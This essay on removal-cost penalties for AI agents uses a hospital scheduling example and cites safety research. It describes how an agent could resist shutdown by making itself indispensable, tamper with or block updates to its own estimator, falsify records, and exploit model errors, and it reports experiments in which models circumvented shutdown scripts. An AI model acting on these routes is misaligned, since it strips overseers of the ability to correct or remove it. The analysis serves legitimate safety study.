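# How an AI agent can game its own estimate of what removing it would cost

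## What a removal-cost penalty measures, and who computes it

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses a series of actions to pursue a goal set by its designers. The people who run an agent will sometimes want to shut it down because it has developed a fault, something better has become available, or they no longer trust it. Even when they can shut it down, they may decide not to because they depend on it. For example, a hospital may be legally and technically able to turn off its scheduling software, but have very good reasons not to if its staff can no longer draw up a schedule without it.

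One proposal for keeping AI agents easy to shut down is to penalise them for this kind of dependence. The designer estimates the agent's *removal cost*, which is what people would lose if they took the agent away now, compared with letting it keep running. A multiple of that estimate, the *removal-cost penalty*, is then subtracted from the score that the agent tries to maximise. This penalty is related to impact penalties, which researchers have proposed for the changes that agents cause in the world.

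A removal-cost penalty is only as accurate as the estimate it uses. The obvious source for that estimate is the agent's own *world model*, the part of the agent that predicts what will happen under different actions or events. The agent would then be producing the estimate itself, and its score would improve whenever the estimate went down.

### Why an agent may gain from being costly to lose

If an agent's goal takes years to reach, shutting the agent down ends its progress, so staying in operation raises its expected score almost whatever the goal is. Philosophers call this the argument from instrumental convergence. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) presents it alongside a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. If the agent's preferences meet six conditions, and it prefers what it expects to happen when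 nobody presses the button, it will reliably act to prevent anyone from pressing it.

Disabling the button is one conspicuous way to do that. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) lists four responses that an agent might make to people who can override it: comply, make itself indispensable, influence those people, or remove them. The paper also splits the power to override into a capacity to intervene (the switch exists and someone can throw it) and a propensity to use that capacity. Indispensability reduces the propensity but leaves the switch working, so testing the switch won't reveal the problem.

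Clark adds that the agent would still have this incentive even if its goal of human welfare were correctly specified, because lowering the chance of an override doesn't necessarily harm anyone. The exception is a goal that counts people's informed control over the agent as part of their welfare.

Clark claims only to show the direction of the incentive, not its strength, and says that whether the agent acts on it depends on the downsides of each response. He also limits the argument to agents that expect no useful correction from their overseers. Thorstad is more doubtful, arguing that an agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and that a request to shut down is itself evidence that continuing would do damage.

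The experiments he reviews are equally mixed. Schlatter and colleagues told thirteen language models, partway through a list of maths problems, that the next step would run a shutdown script, and the three most capable models got round it in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When a team at DeepMind explained to three leading models how to comply, they stopped resisting. These experiments did not test whether a model would make itself costly to lose. So an agent with a long-term goal *may* gain from dependence, and a designer who penalises dependence is guarding against that possibility.

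The insurance is also worth having because dependence can grow without any agent profiting from it. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of helping people. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes (closed computing environments). Its designers make the inner one weak enough that an AI with any worrying capability would escape it and reach an off button. A dangerously capable AI would therefore switch itself off.

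Conitzer then imagines that the arrangement works too well. The AI spends its time helping instead of getting out, and people become extremely dependent on it, perhaps for their survival, before it one day finds the button. Conitzer suggests that people might return to a slightly weaker predecessor if the damage is not too immediate. But if the AI got out because of some widely publicised discovery, the predecessor may be able to get out as well. He would prefer exits that an AI either finds at once or never finds.

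The AI in this scenario gains nothing from people's dependence on it, since its goal is the opposite of survival. People rely on it because it is useful, and they lose as much when it stops as they would if a scheming agent had deliberately made them dependent. Ordinary institutions can get into the same position. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, and still find intervention hard because it has no workable alternative. It lists independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested changeover procedures as remedies. A removal-cost penalty would give the agent a reason to leave these intact.

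### Two losses in one number

Suppose a hospital buys an agent to schedule its operating theatres, beds and staff. Human planners used to do this work, and the hospital handled 100 units of service a week. With the agent it handles 130. After a year the planners are out of practice, some have left, and the old procedures no longer match the wards. If the managers removed the agent now, the hospital would handle 60 units a week.

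| World | Units of service a week | Can anyone observe it while the agent runs? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps running | 130 | Yes |
| The managers remove the agent after a year | 60 | No |
| The hospital never deployed the agent | 100 | No |

The removal cost is 130 − 60 = 70, which combines two different losses. Thirty units are *forgone benefit*, the loss of the agent's help, which alone would return the hospital to where it stood before the agent came. The other forty are *lost fallback*, because the planners can no longer do what they could do then.

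The distinction affects whether the managers shut the agent down. Suppose they discover that it has been wrongly putting off a certain class of patients, and judge the harm to be 50 units a week. The agent is now worth 80 to them. They would remove it the same day if the planners could still handle 100, but the planners can now handle only 60, so the managers keep it. Because the planners have lost capacity, a fault must do more than 70 units of harm a week to lead to removal, rather than more than 30.

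These managers are rational, like the human in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016). In that game, a robot can act at once, propose its action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human switches it off exactly when that improves her own utility. *The Off-Switch Game* proves that the robot then never gains from disabling the switch, and that it does strictly better by leaving the switch alone if it is unsure whether its action would help or harm her. But the game fixes the value of the switched-off outcome at zero, whatever the robot does. In the hospital, a year of the agent's operation has lowered that value from 100 to 60. The managers therefore reach a different decision by the same rule, even though the agent has not touched the switch.

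Bargaining theory has names for the two lower figures. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, distinguishes the no-interaction baseline, how a party would fare had it never met the other, from the disagreement point, how it would fare if dealings broke down. In the hospital these are 100 and 60. Bargaining guarantees a party only its disagreement point, so an arrangement can be peaceful and acceptable to everyone and still leave people worse off than if the AI had never existed. The hospital is in that position when it keeps a faulty agent worth 80. In Mohseni's model, the disagreement point falls below the baseline because of conflict or competition for resources. Here it falls because planners stop planning, but the consequence for the weaker party is the same.

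### Which part to penalise

With a penalty on the whole removal cost, the agent's objective reads:

score = task reward − *w* × estimated removal cost

The designer picks the weight *w*. If the task reward is the service the hospital delivers, and the removal cost is that service minus the service after removal, then the score equals (1 − *w*) × service with the agent + *w* × service after removal. The service that patients actually receive drops out of the score when *w* is 1 and counts against the agent when *w* is above 1.

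Two agents might both leave the planners fully practised, so that the hospital would handle 100 without either of them. One raises service to 130 and the other to 105. At a weight of 2, the better agent scores 130 − 60 = 70 and the weaker one scores 105 − 10 = 95. The agent that does less for patients therefore scores higher, although neither has harmed the planners. Thorstad uses the term "safety tax" for performance given up in exchange for safety. Here the hospital gives up the performance but gets no safety for it, because the planners could take over from either agent equally well.

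There is also little case for independence as an end in itself. Delegation is often sensible, and *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) proposes aiming for "governable dependence", in which people keep the abilities their role still requires, such as supervising a system or recovering from its failure. For the hospital, that means having planners who could take over from the agent, even if they can't plan as well as it does.

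So it makes sense to penalize the lost fallback, the 40. At the same weight of 2, an agent that does all the scheduling itself scores 130 − 80 = 50. If it leaves one day a week to the planners, and the hospital handles 120 with the agent and 95 without it, the lost fallback shrinks to 5 and the score rises to 120 − 10 = 110.

This improvement requires someone to work out a second *counterfactual*, a world that did not come about. The designer finds the removal cost by comparing the running hospital with the hospital after removal. But to find how much of that cost is lost fallback, the designer must also know how the hospital would be doing if it had never deployed the agent. That world is the *baseline*, the alternative to which we compare the actual or predicted world.

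The baseline of 100 can affect the agent's choices because it determines where the penalty stops falling. Lost fallback cannot go below zero, so the penalty must not either. Without that limit, the agent would keep earning points for drilling the planners up to 120 or 140, leaving the patients worse off in the meantime. If the penalty were plain subtraction with no limit, the 100 would be the same for every plan and could not change their order.

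No published or deployed system is known to penalise exactly this quantity, so the evidence about how such a penalty would behave comes from closely related work. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes an objective for personal assistants that adds points for lasting gains in the user's own ability and subtracts a weighted term for "harmful dependence". In the mathematical model of *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), people who delegate work to an AI suffer a harsher loss whenever someone detects that the AI produced the output. That loss penalises use of the AI, so a hospital that used its agent heavily would incur it in full even if it kept its planners in practice.

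The closest experiment, *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), uses a similar estimate with the opposite sign. Its driving assistant estimates how much better a learner would do with help than without in each situation on the road, the same kind of subtraction as 130 − 60. It treats a large gap as room to learn, and steers learners towards those situations while easing off its help. In trials with 60 people, learners gained up to seven times as much unassisted skill as with standard shared control. The estimator learns from episodes in which the learner actually drives alone.

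### Who makes the estimate

A hospital cannot easily copy that last feature. While the agent runs, the managers see only the 130. They have never seen the 60. They saw 100 a year ago, but the baseline is what the planners would be handling *now*. Suppose two of the best planners would have retired in any case and the hospital would have slipped to 90. Penalizing the agent for a shortfall from 100 would then blame it for ten units it had nothing to do with. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) reports that agents penalized for every departure from the starting state can begin to interfere with changes they did not cause. Both the 60 and the baseline therefore have to be predicted.

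The *estimator* is whatever makes the prediction. It could be a panel of hospital managers, a separate model the designer trains for the purpose, or the agent's own world model. Designers tend to favor the agent's own model, for two good reasons.

One reason to have the scheduling agent estimate its own removal cost is accuracy. It has a year of data on every ward, including records of which tasks the planners still do and how often they need correcting. There may be nobody else in the building who can forecast a week without the agent half as well. A separate model would need the same data and the same skill at using it, and would probably be less accurate.

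The other reason is that the penalty is supposed to influence what the agent does, so the agent needs a figure for each plan before it carries any of them out. It may compare thousands of candidate schedules in an afternoon, too many for a panel to rate. The managers could switch the agent off for a week and measure the loss, but that week's patients would lose 70 units of service, and the managers would get a true figure only for the plan the agent has already followed, not for the plans it is still considering.

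The longer an action's effects take to appear, the more the penalty depends on a model to predict them. One week without practice does planners no visible harm, but over fifty weeks the hospital loses 40 units. A penalty calculated only one step ahead will miss nearly all of this loss. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a toy case with exact numbers. An agent will shut down unless it disables its off switch within two time steps, and it is penalized for any change in its ability to collect one point for each step it stays on. If each later point counts for 99 per cent of the one before, disabling the switch is worth 100 points and should incur a penalty of 100. But comparing it with a single step of doing nothing gives a penalty of 1, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The suggested fix is to use a model to simulate both courses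 of action and compare where they end.

### How the estimate can fall while dependence grows

The estimated removal cost can fall in three ways while people's real dependence stays the same or gets worse. First, the prediction can be wrong or distorted, as when the estimator gives 95 for the hospital without its agent and the true figure is 60. Second, the dependence can pass to another system. Removing the agent then does little harm because a program it built, or a later product that took over its work, now does the scheduling that the planners have forgotten how to do. Third, the dependence can be spread over several systems that cover for one another, so that removing any one does almost no harm but removing them all would bring the hospital to a halt.

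On the first of these routes, a wrong estimate may or may not be deliberate, and the two cases look alike from outside. In a deliberate case, the agent might give the planners only easy cases during the weeks from which the estimator learns, so that their unassisted record looks good. The error is deliberate only if the agent has a better figure available and acts so that the estimator arrives at a different one. If the estimator is the agent's own world model, the better figure must be held somewhere outside the part that supplies the penalty, which is possible in a large learned system but is a further assumption.

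The other kind of error needs no such assumption. Suppose the agent compares 1,000 plans that all deliver the same service and would each actually reduce the hospital's fallback by 40 units. Suppose also that the estimates are not deliberately distorted and are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10 units. The lowest of the 1,000 estimates will typically be about 32 units below the true loss. The agent picks that plan because its estimated loss of about 8 units gives it the best score, but the hospital actually loses 40 units.

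*Model exploitation* means choosing a plan because the world model wrongly rates it above another. A plain search for the highest score produces it without any intent. An auditor who read the agent's reasoning for signs of deceit might catch the agent that hands out easy cases. But the search over 1,000 plans would involve no deceit, so the auditor would have to test the chosen plan's estimate against something other than the model that produced it.

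## Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty, computed by the AI itself

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed a penalty that an AI would calculate for itself, and listed reasons to worry about having it do so. They were concerned with more than dependence. A very powerful AI told to make paperclips or filter spam could do enormous damage while obeying, and nobody can list in advance everything it should avoid. So they wanted to give the AI a second aim, to leave the world much as it would otherwise have been.

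The AI maximises

U = u − μR

where u is the score for the task, R measures the AI's impact and μ is the weight on that impact. The hospital's score has the same form, with the removal cost in place of R. Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper limit on u, and set it so that the AI can get close to the limit without much difficulty. Otherwise a large enough gain on the task could pay for any amount of impact.

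The weight μ is harder to set. A designer could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it gradually until the AI does something useful. But the useful range may be very narrow. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might still do nothing after a million small reductions, then be dangerous after the next one.

### The world in which nobody switched it on

In Armstrong and Levinstein's setup, the signal that switches the AI on travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through. To measure its impact, the AI compares the futures that are likely given X with those that are likely given not-X, where it never came on. The gas is there only to make not-X possible, and the AI can estimate what the world would be like given not-X however improbable not-X is.

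Any two futures differ in the position of some atom, so the comparison has to ignore most details. Armstrong and Levinstein describe each possible world by a list of values, V, for millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds with the same list count as the same world. Impact is then the largest difference that the AI's presence makes to the probability of any one list:

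R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | not X)|

Nobody has to measure the air pressure in Dhaka. The AI only needs its best estimate of the two probabilities.

Suppose the list has one entry, the hospital's weekly service a year from now. The probability of handling about 130 units is 0.90 with the agent and 0.02 without it. For about 100 units, it is 0.05 with the agent and 0.90 without it. The differences are 0.88 and 0.85, so R is 0.88.

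The formula can understate the agent's effect when the list grows. Adding twenty entries that have nothing to do with the agent, each as unpredictable as a coin toss, splits every outcome for the hospital into about a million equally likely lists. The largest difference then falls from 0.88 to less than a millionth, although the agent has exactly the same effect on the hospital. Armstrong and Levinstein want a long list because it should be hard for an AI to gain power without disturbing something on it. They allow for "softer" versions of the maximum, and adding up all the differences would avoid this problem.

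### Never switched on, or switched off later

The not-X worlds correspond to the hospital that never deployed its agent. Time also passes in them, so planners who would have retired anyway still retire. This baseline therefore gives the hospital the 100 it needs to calculate its lost fallback.

R compares a world where the AI runs (X) with one where it never ran (not-X), so it leaves out what would happen if the managers switched the agent off after a year. Suppose an agent does all the scheduling but keeps service at exactly 100, the same level as if it had never run. Judged by weekly service alone, X and not-X look the same, so R is 0. Yet service would fall to 60 if the managers removed the agent, and that removal cost of 40 consists entirely of lost fallback. R would reflect this loss only if the list of variables it compares included something like the number of schedules the planners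 draw up themselves.

R can also be large when the removal cost is zero. This would happen if an agent raised service to 130 and trained the planners to reach 130 without the agent's help.

A designer could add a second event to the formalism, the removal of the agent after a year. Expected service is 130 given X and no removal, 60 given X and removal, and 100 given not-X. The removal cost is therefore 130 − 60 = 70, and the lost fallback is 100 − 60 = 40. But the removal would have to happen by chance, as the failure of the signal does, because managers usually remove an agent when something has gone wrong, and the weeks after such a removal would be bad partly for that reason. An accidentally severed cable would isolate the effect of losing the agent. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge in a footnote that conditional probabilities mix evidence with effects in this way, but they set the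 matter aside for simplicity.

### If the AI changes its own estimator

The paper's closing list of known issues includes the risk that the AI might modify P′, its own probability module, which it uses to calculate R. If P′ gave identical forecasts for X and not-X, R would be zero whatever the AI did.

Armstrong and Levinstein first argue that this shouldn't matter. The AI's present aim includes having a low impact. If it replaced P′ with a module that always put R at zero, its later self would have no reason to limit its impact, which would be large. The present AI predicts this, counts it against the change and leaves P′ alone. For the same reason, it would make sure that any future copies of itself were at least as careful.

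They write that this "does not feel fully reassuring", and their doubts are mostly about programming. The code might define P′ as whatever comes out of a certain piece of hardware, "that box over there". Changing the hardware would then change what R means, and the AI would be committed to a number it could alter. The estimate may also depend on steps that nobody thought of as part of P′, such as the processing that turns raw sensor readings into its inputs. Changing those steps could lower R while leaving P′ intact.

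A more general doubt is that R is not a utility function, meaning a fixed score for each outcome, since its value depends on the AI's own calculations. They cite the computer scientist Steve Omohundro for the view that an agent will try to change any goal that is not a utility function. (They also mention that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact between them, which protecting P′ would do nothing to prevent.)

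The reassuring argument relies on the unstated premise that the AI uses its *present* P′ to judge what would happen after the change. Whether an agent gains from corrupting its estimator depends largely on whether that premise is true.

### Today's estimator or tomorrow's readout

Suppose the hospital penalises the whole removal cost at a weight of 0.4. The weight is below 1 so that better service still raises the score. If the agent does all the scheduling, it scores 130 − 0.4 × 70 = 102. If it leaves one day a week to the planners, the hospital handles 120 with the agent and 95 without it, and the agent scores 120 − 0.4 × 25 = 110. The agent could also do all the scheduling and alter the estimator so that next year's readout falls from 70 to 0. Suppose the computing time for this tampering takes 1 point off the score and the patients are unaffected.

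One agent scores a plan using the number it predicts the estimator will output next year. For this agent, tampering scores 130 − 0 − 1 = 129, more than either honest plan. Such an agent gains from tampering whenever the weight times the fall in the readout is more than the points it loses by causing that fall, and here it loses 1 point to reduce the penalty by 28.

Another agent predicts what the hospital will be like next year and applies today's estimator to that prediction. It predicts that the planners will be able to handle 60 units, whatever the altered estimator outputs by then. Tampering scores 130 − 28 − 1 = 101, which is worse than doing all the scheduling honestly and much worse than letting the planners practise.

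Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the same choice for an agent's whole reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a score. They trace the second design to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite themselves, and illustrate it in a small grid world where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. The user will correct the mistake if the agent passes the user's square, and two other squares let the agent change the rewards itself. A standard agent changes the reward function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

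The agent that uses its present reward function comes in two versions. One takes account of how a new reward function would change its later actions, so it avoids the user and goes on gathering rocks. The other plans as if its present reward function would govern everything it does later, so it has no reason to avoid the user. It receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

The difference could matter a good deal in the hospital. Suppose today's estimator wrongly estimates that the planners could handle 95 units whether or not they practise. Doing all the scheduling then scores 130 − 0.4 × 35 = 116, and leaving a day to the planners scores 110. The engineers plan an update that will bring in the true figures. An agent of the first version predicts that the update will make it switch to the plan worth 110. By its current estimate, that would lose 6 points a week, so it has a reason to block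 the update.

The AI in Armstrong and Levinstein's reassuring argument is of this first version. Its commitment would protect P′ from corruption, but would also protect a faulty P′ from repair. The second version accepts the repair but has no reason to guard the estimator against accidents. Everitt and colleagues leave the designer to decide whether guarding the estimator or being able to repair it matters more. They add that some existing learning algorithms may tend toward one version or the other without anyone intending it.

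Their results also require the reward function to be "private", meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. A removal-cost estimate is unlikely to be private, because managers will want to see it. If managers gave the agent more wards because they saw a reading of 0, and service rose by 10 units while the fallback stayed at 60, the agent would gain 6 points after the penalty. Even an agent that scored plans with today's estimator could then gain by giving up 1 point to alter next year's readout.

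### False records

The agent could also falsify the ward records that the hospital's estimator uses, without changing the estimator itself. If it added invented cases that the planners had handled well, the estimator would return 0. This is Armstrong and Levinstein's worry about input processing, and scoring with today's estimator doesn't necessarily remove it. If an agent planning to falsify the records applies today's estimator to the *records* it predicts for next year, those records will be false and it will still get 0.

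In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study this kind of cheating with an imaginary device called the delusion box. The box sits between the agent and the world, and the agent can program it to change what the agent observes in any way. They consider four agents, which respectively seek reward, a goal, correct predictions and knowledge. The reward-seeking agent can set its reward signal to the maximum. The goal-seeking agent can show itself the observations that count as success, and the prediction-seeking agent can feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, since it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

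Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments, not full proofs. They give a threshold for the reward-seeking agent, which will use the delusion box at the latest when its probability that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box and the maximum is 1. If r is one half, the threshold is two-thirds. They also argue that when the environment can rewrite the agent's program, an agent with a delusion box may behave exactly like one whose only aim is to keep its program intact. The false rewards end if the agent stops running, so an agent that had faked its own removal cost could have an extra reason to resist removal.

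Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replied that an agent should score the state of the world as its model represents it, and treat observations only as evidence about that state. He compares this with his concern for his dogs. He can't see them, but he is satisfied because he believes they are resting in the kitchen. A picture of contented dogs would not satisfy him if he knew it was false.

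In one of his two worked examples, the agent can observe a switch that keeps its position for four steps and then resets at random. The agent earns a point whenever it correctly predicts the next position. By watching the switch, it can predict three steps out of four correctly and guess the other, averaging 0.875 points per step. If it overwrites its own observations, it loses track of the switch and averages only 0.5, so it leaves them alone.

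With these two protections, the hospital has three possible agents. They score the plans as follows:

| Plan | Scores by next year's readout | Applies today's estimator to predicted records | Applies today's estimator to the predicted state of the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do all the scheduling | 102 | 102 | 102 |
| Leave one day a week to the planners | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Do all the scheduling and alter the estimator | 129 | 101 | 101 |
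| Do all the scheduling and falsify the records | 129 | 129 | 101 |

Only the agent in the last column chooses to let the planners practise.

Hibbard's reply only partly applies here. His agent earns points for being right about the switch, so it benefits from good observations. The hospital's agent earns more when the removal cost is low, and an accurate estimate of that cost helps it only if it leads to a better plan. It has no reason to falsify the records, because its model puts the loss at 70 whether or not it does, but it may have little reason to look after them. Hibbard points out that even his agents would stop valuing observation in a world they could already predict perfectly. He also says he has two examples and no proof for agents in general.

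He does prove a version of Armstrong and Levinstein's reassuring argument. A self-modifying agent will keep its utility function if it discounts the future at a constant rate, changes itself only for a strict gain, and runs on a program that its environment can neither read nor write. The last condition is hard to meet for software on a hospital server, where anything with access to the disk can change the program.

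Designers may not be able to choose which column their agent falls into, either. If they train it by showing it the readout every week, the agent has to infer what the penalty is for. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* considers an idealised agent that learns its goal from observations this way. Every observation fits two explanations, that the designers care about the loss to the hospital or that they care about the number reporting it. Because the agent can never rule out the second, it has an incentive to interfere with the number. Weekly readouts alone therefore cannot teach the agent the scoring rule, so designers who want the last column would need to write that rule into its planning procedure.

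### Planning in an edited world

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a way to build that rule in. The agent learns a model of the real world as usual, and its designers specify a planning world that deliberately differs from it. The agent finds the best action in the planning world and takes the same action in the real one. If the designers specify that an event does not affect the agent's score in the planning world, the agent has no direct incentive to cause or prevent it.

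His main example is an agent with an input terminal that people can use to send it improved reward functions. Suppose the current function counts new paperclips. The agent can make 10 paperclips, or it can use the terminal to enter a function that gives 10^10000 points per step. An agent that plans in an accurate model of the world enters the new function. The reward is so large that it would do this even if it had to fight people for the terminal with a 1 per cent chance of winning.

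For the safer version, Holtman redraws the planning world so that the reward function currently in the terminal scores every future step. In that world, the agent gains nothing by entering a new function, so it makes paperclips. In the real world, it still reads the terminal at every step and follows whatever function people have put in. Like the agent that gathered diamonds in the grid world, it neither seeks a new reward function nor resists one.

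The hospital's designers could treat the estimator in the same way. In the planning world, today's estimator would evaluate each future state of the hospital, and next year's readout would have no effect. Altering the estimator would then score 101, as in the last column of the table. The agent would have no reason to prevent engineers from installing a better estimator, and would start using the new one at the next step. The designers would still need a separate simulation of the hospital without its agent to produce the 60.

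Holtman notes that this removes only direct incentives. A paperclip maker that has no use for the terminal's signal may still want the terminal for scrap metal, so he suggests placing it far from the factory and keeping a more accessible supply of metal nearby. In the hospital, a scheduling agent that needs more memory might similarly take it from the program that runs the estimator. The readout would then fail, although the agent gained nothing from the failure itself.

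A more serious difficulty is that the estimate has to reach the agent's hardware as a signal. If the score refers to that signal, an agent with a good enough model of its own hardware could raise its score by interfering with the circuits. Holtman suggests capping what an agent could possibly gain this way and putting alarms around the hardware that trigger a penalty larger than the cap.

If the designers don't let a removal-cost penalty fall below zero, the agent can gain only a limited amount by gaming it. Forcing the reading from 70 down to 0 gains it 28 points. Suppose the fine for setting off an alarm is 200 times that, or 5,600 points. An agent with a 99 per cent chance of getting past the alarms would still expect to lose 56 points in fines, twice what it could gain. This calculation depends on the agent's model predicting the alarms correctly, and Holtman says that no such measure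 brings the risk to zero.

### Honest error

None of these designs makes the estimate accurate. If the agent in the last column uses the faulty estimator, which predicts that the planners could handle 95 units whether or not they practise, it does all the scheduling, because that scores 116 and leaving a day to the planners scores 110. With the true figures, doing all the scheduling would score 102 and leaving a day would still score 110. After a year the planners can handle only 60 units, although nobody has altered the estimator or its records.

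Hibbard (2013) concedes the point in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* with a simpler case. If he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. Everitt and colleagues likewise limit their claims to tampering. An agent that leaves its predictive model alone can still do badly if the reward function relies on a wrong interpretation of what the model represents, or if the designers specified the wrong reward.

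In Armstrong and Levinstein's design, a weak model also tends to lower the penalty R. They note that when an AI cannot predict an outcome well, its probabilities for that outcome given X and given not-X are likely to be closer together. They count this as an advantage because it avoids penalizing the AI for accidents, such as tipping a very close election by serving a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast.

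But planners lose their skills slowly and for many small reasons, and a model may be no better at predicting this loss of skill than at predicting the voter. The agent's penalty would then be small for a loss of 40 units a week. Holtman's method can't correct the figure, because the designers would already need to know the true loss to write it into the planning world.

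## Planning with an imperfect world model: the 2026 exploitability results

An agent can game the estimate of its removal cost without changing the estimator, because searching for the highest-scoring plan favours plans that the agent's world model scores too highly.

### The lowest of a hundred estimates

When the scheduling agent chose among 1,000 plans, the lowest estimate was typically about 32 units too low. The same effect occurs with fewer plans. If 100 plans deliver the same service, each with a true removal cost of 70 units a week, and the independent errors again have a standard deviation of 10, the lowest estimate will average about 45, which is 25 too low. With sixteen plans it would be about 18 too low, and with four about 10.

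Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of selection questions. Hu and Tang also scored the final instructions on 600 questions not used for selection. With 16 selection questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on the other 600. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

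A standard fix is to shrink each estimate towards the average. If the plans' true removal costs also had a standard deviation of 10, half the variance in the estimates would come from error, and the best guess for each plan would be halfway between its estimate and the average. In one of Hu and Tang's tests with 16 questions, shrinkage cut the average error in the winners' measured advantage from 5.0 points to 0.6.

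In the hospital, though, shrinkage would improve the figure that the managers read more than it would improve the agent's choice. If the errors are all the same size and the plans deliver the same service, shrinking the estimates leaves them in the same order, so the agent chooses the same plan. A model that is accurate in general is not enough either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves that decisions based on a model can turn out worse than predicted even when the model has a small average error and changes little when retrained on fresh data.

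### Two plans in the wrong order

The 100 plans were equally good, so the agent's choice among them did not harm the hospital. Harm arises when the model ranks a worse plan above a better one, which is how *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) defines model exploitation.

They work with a finite number of states and actions. A transition model gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function gives a number of points for each action in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value, J, is the total reward it can expect, with each step counting for a fraction γ of the one before. Two transition models T and T′, such as reality and the agent's world model, are exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

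J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

The faulty estimator that ignores practice creates such a pair. It ranks doing all the scheduling above leaving the planners a day a week, by 116 to 110, when the true scores are 102 and 110. (Here the error is in the penalty as well as the forecast, which complicates matters later.)

The definition ignores how large the reversal is and whether the agent would ever compare the two policies. A model that ranked two hopeless plans in the wrong order would still count as exploitable, even if it ranked the best plan correctly. The theorems therefore show that an opportunity for exploitation exists, but not whether a given agent will find it.

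A model is trivial if it gives every policy the same value, and two models are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order, even with different values. Proposition 1 is that any pair of models outside these two uninteresting cases is exploitable if the agent can choose among all non-stationary policies, which may change from one time step to the next.

If two models order the policies differently but never rank any pair in opposite orders, there must be two policies that are tied under one model but not under the other. Blending one of these policies with a little of some better or worse policy will break the tie in the direction opposite to the other model's ranking. If the blend is slight enough, the other model's ranking stays the same, so the two models now rank the pair in opposite orders. Non-stationary policies allow such blends.

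Stationary policies, which use the same rule at every step, are harder to handle because their values don't change linearly as the agent blends them. The main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an *open set*, meaning some policy and all others whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. An agent has such a set if it can pass 30 per cent of a certain kind of case to the planners, or 29.9 or 30.1 per cent, and can adjust its other decisions just as finely.

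At any policy in the open set, each model has a direction of adjustment that raises the policy's value fastest. If the two directions differ, some small adjustment raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other, which gives an exploitable pair. The paper proves that if the directions agree everywhere in the open set, the models must rank all the policies in the same order.

The problem remains if the agent may use only policies within some fixed margin of the best, or only policies that are almost deterministic, because the theorem still holds in both cases.

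This result does not cover an agent that picks from a list of 100 written plans, since that is a finite set. In reward hacking, the reward function is wrong instead of the transition model. For that case, Joar Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, on almost any finite set of policies, every reward function has a substitute that orders the policies somewhat differently without reversing any preference. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that transition models have no such guarantee.

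Its counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy earns the full reward in both states, another earns nothing in either, and the third earns it in only one. The third policy ranks between the other two whatever the transition probabilities. No substitute model could order them differently, so the kind of substitute guaranteed by Skalse and colleagues doesn't exist here. This case is harmless because no error about transitions could mislead an agent choosing among these policies. The question remains open for finite policy sets in general, and whether 100 particular plans include a reversal depends on the plans and the model.

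### How far ahead the agent can plan

Since tiny reversals hardly matter, the paper also defines a version with a tolerance, ε. Two models are ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε. In the hospital example, the margins are 8 and 6, so the reversal counts at a tolerance of 5 but not at 10.

For this version there is a guarantee. Let the reward for one step lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the two models in the probability of any event at the next step, whatever the state and action. The *safe horizon* is

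H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

The agent's effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of future steps that matter in its plans. If this horizon is at most H, the models are not ε-exploitable on any set of policies.

Suppose each step is a week and the model's probabilities are never wrong by more than one percentage point, so δ is 0.01. If the designers can tolerate a reversal worth one week's maximum reward, ε is 1 and H is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 weeks. But planners lose their skills over about fifty weeks. With an effective horizon of 50 weeks and the same model error, the theorem can rule out only reversals worth more than about 16 weeks' reward. To lower that threshold to one week's reward, the model's largest error would have to be below about 0.0004.

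A penalty that covers only the next few weeks misses most of the loss of skill, but one that covers a year needs a far better model than the designers are likely to have.

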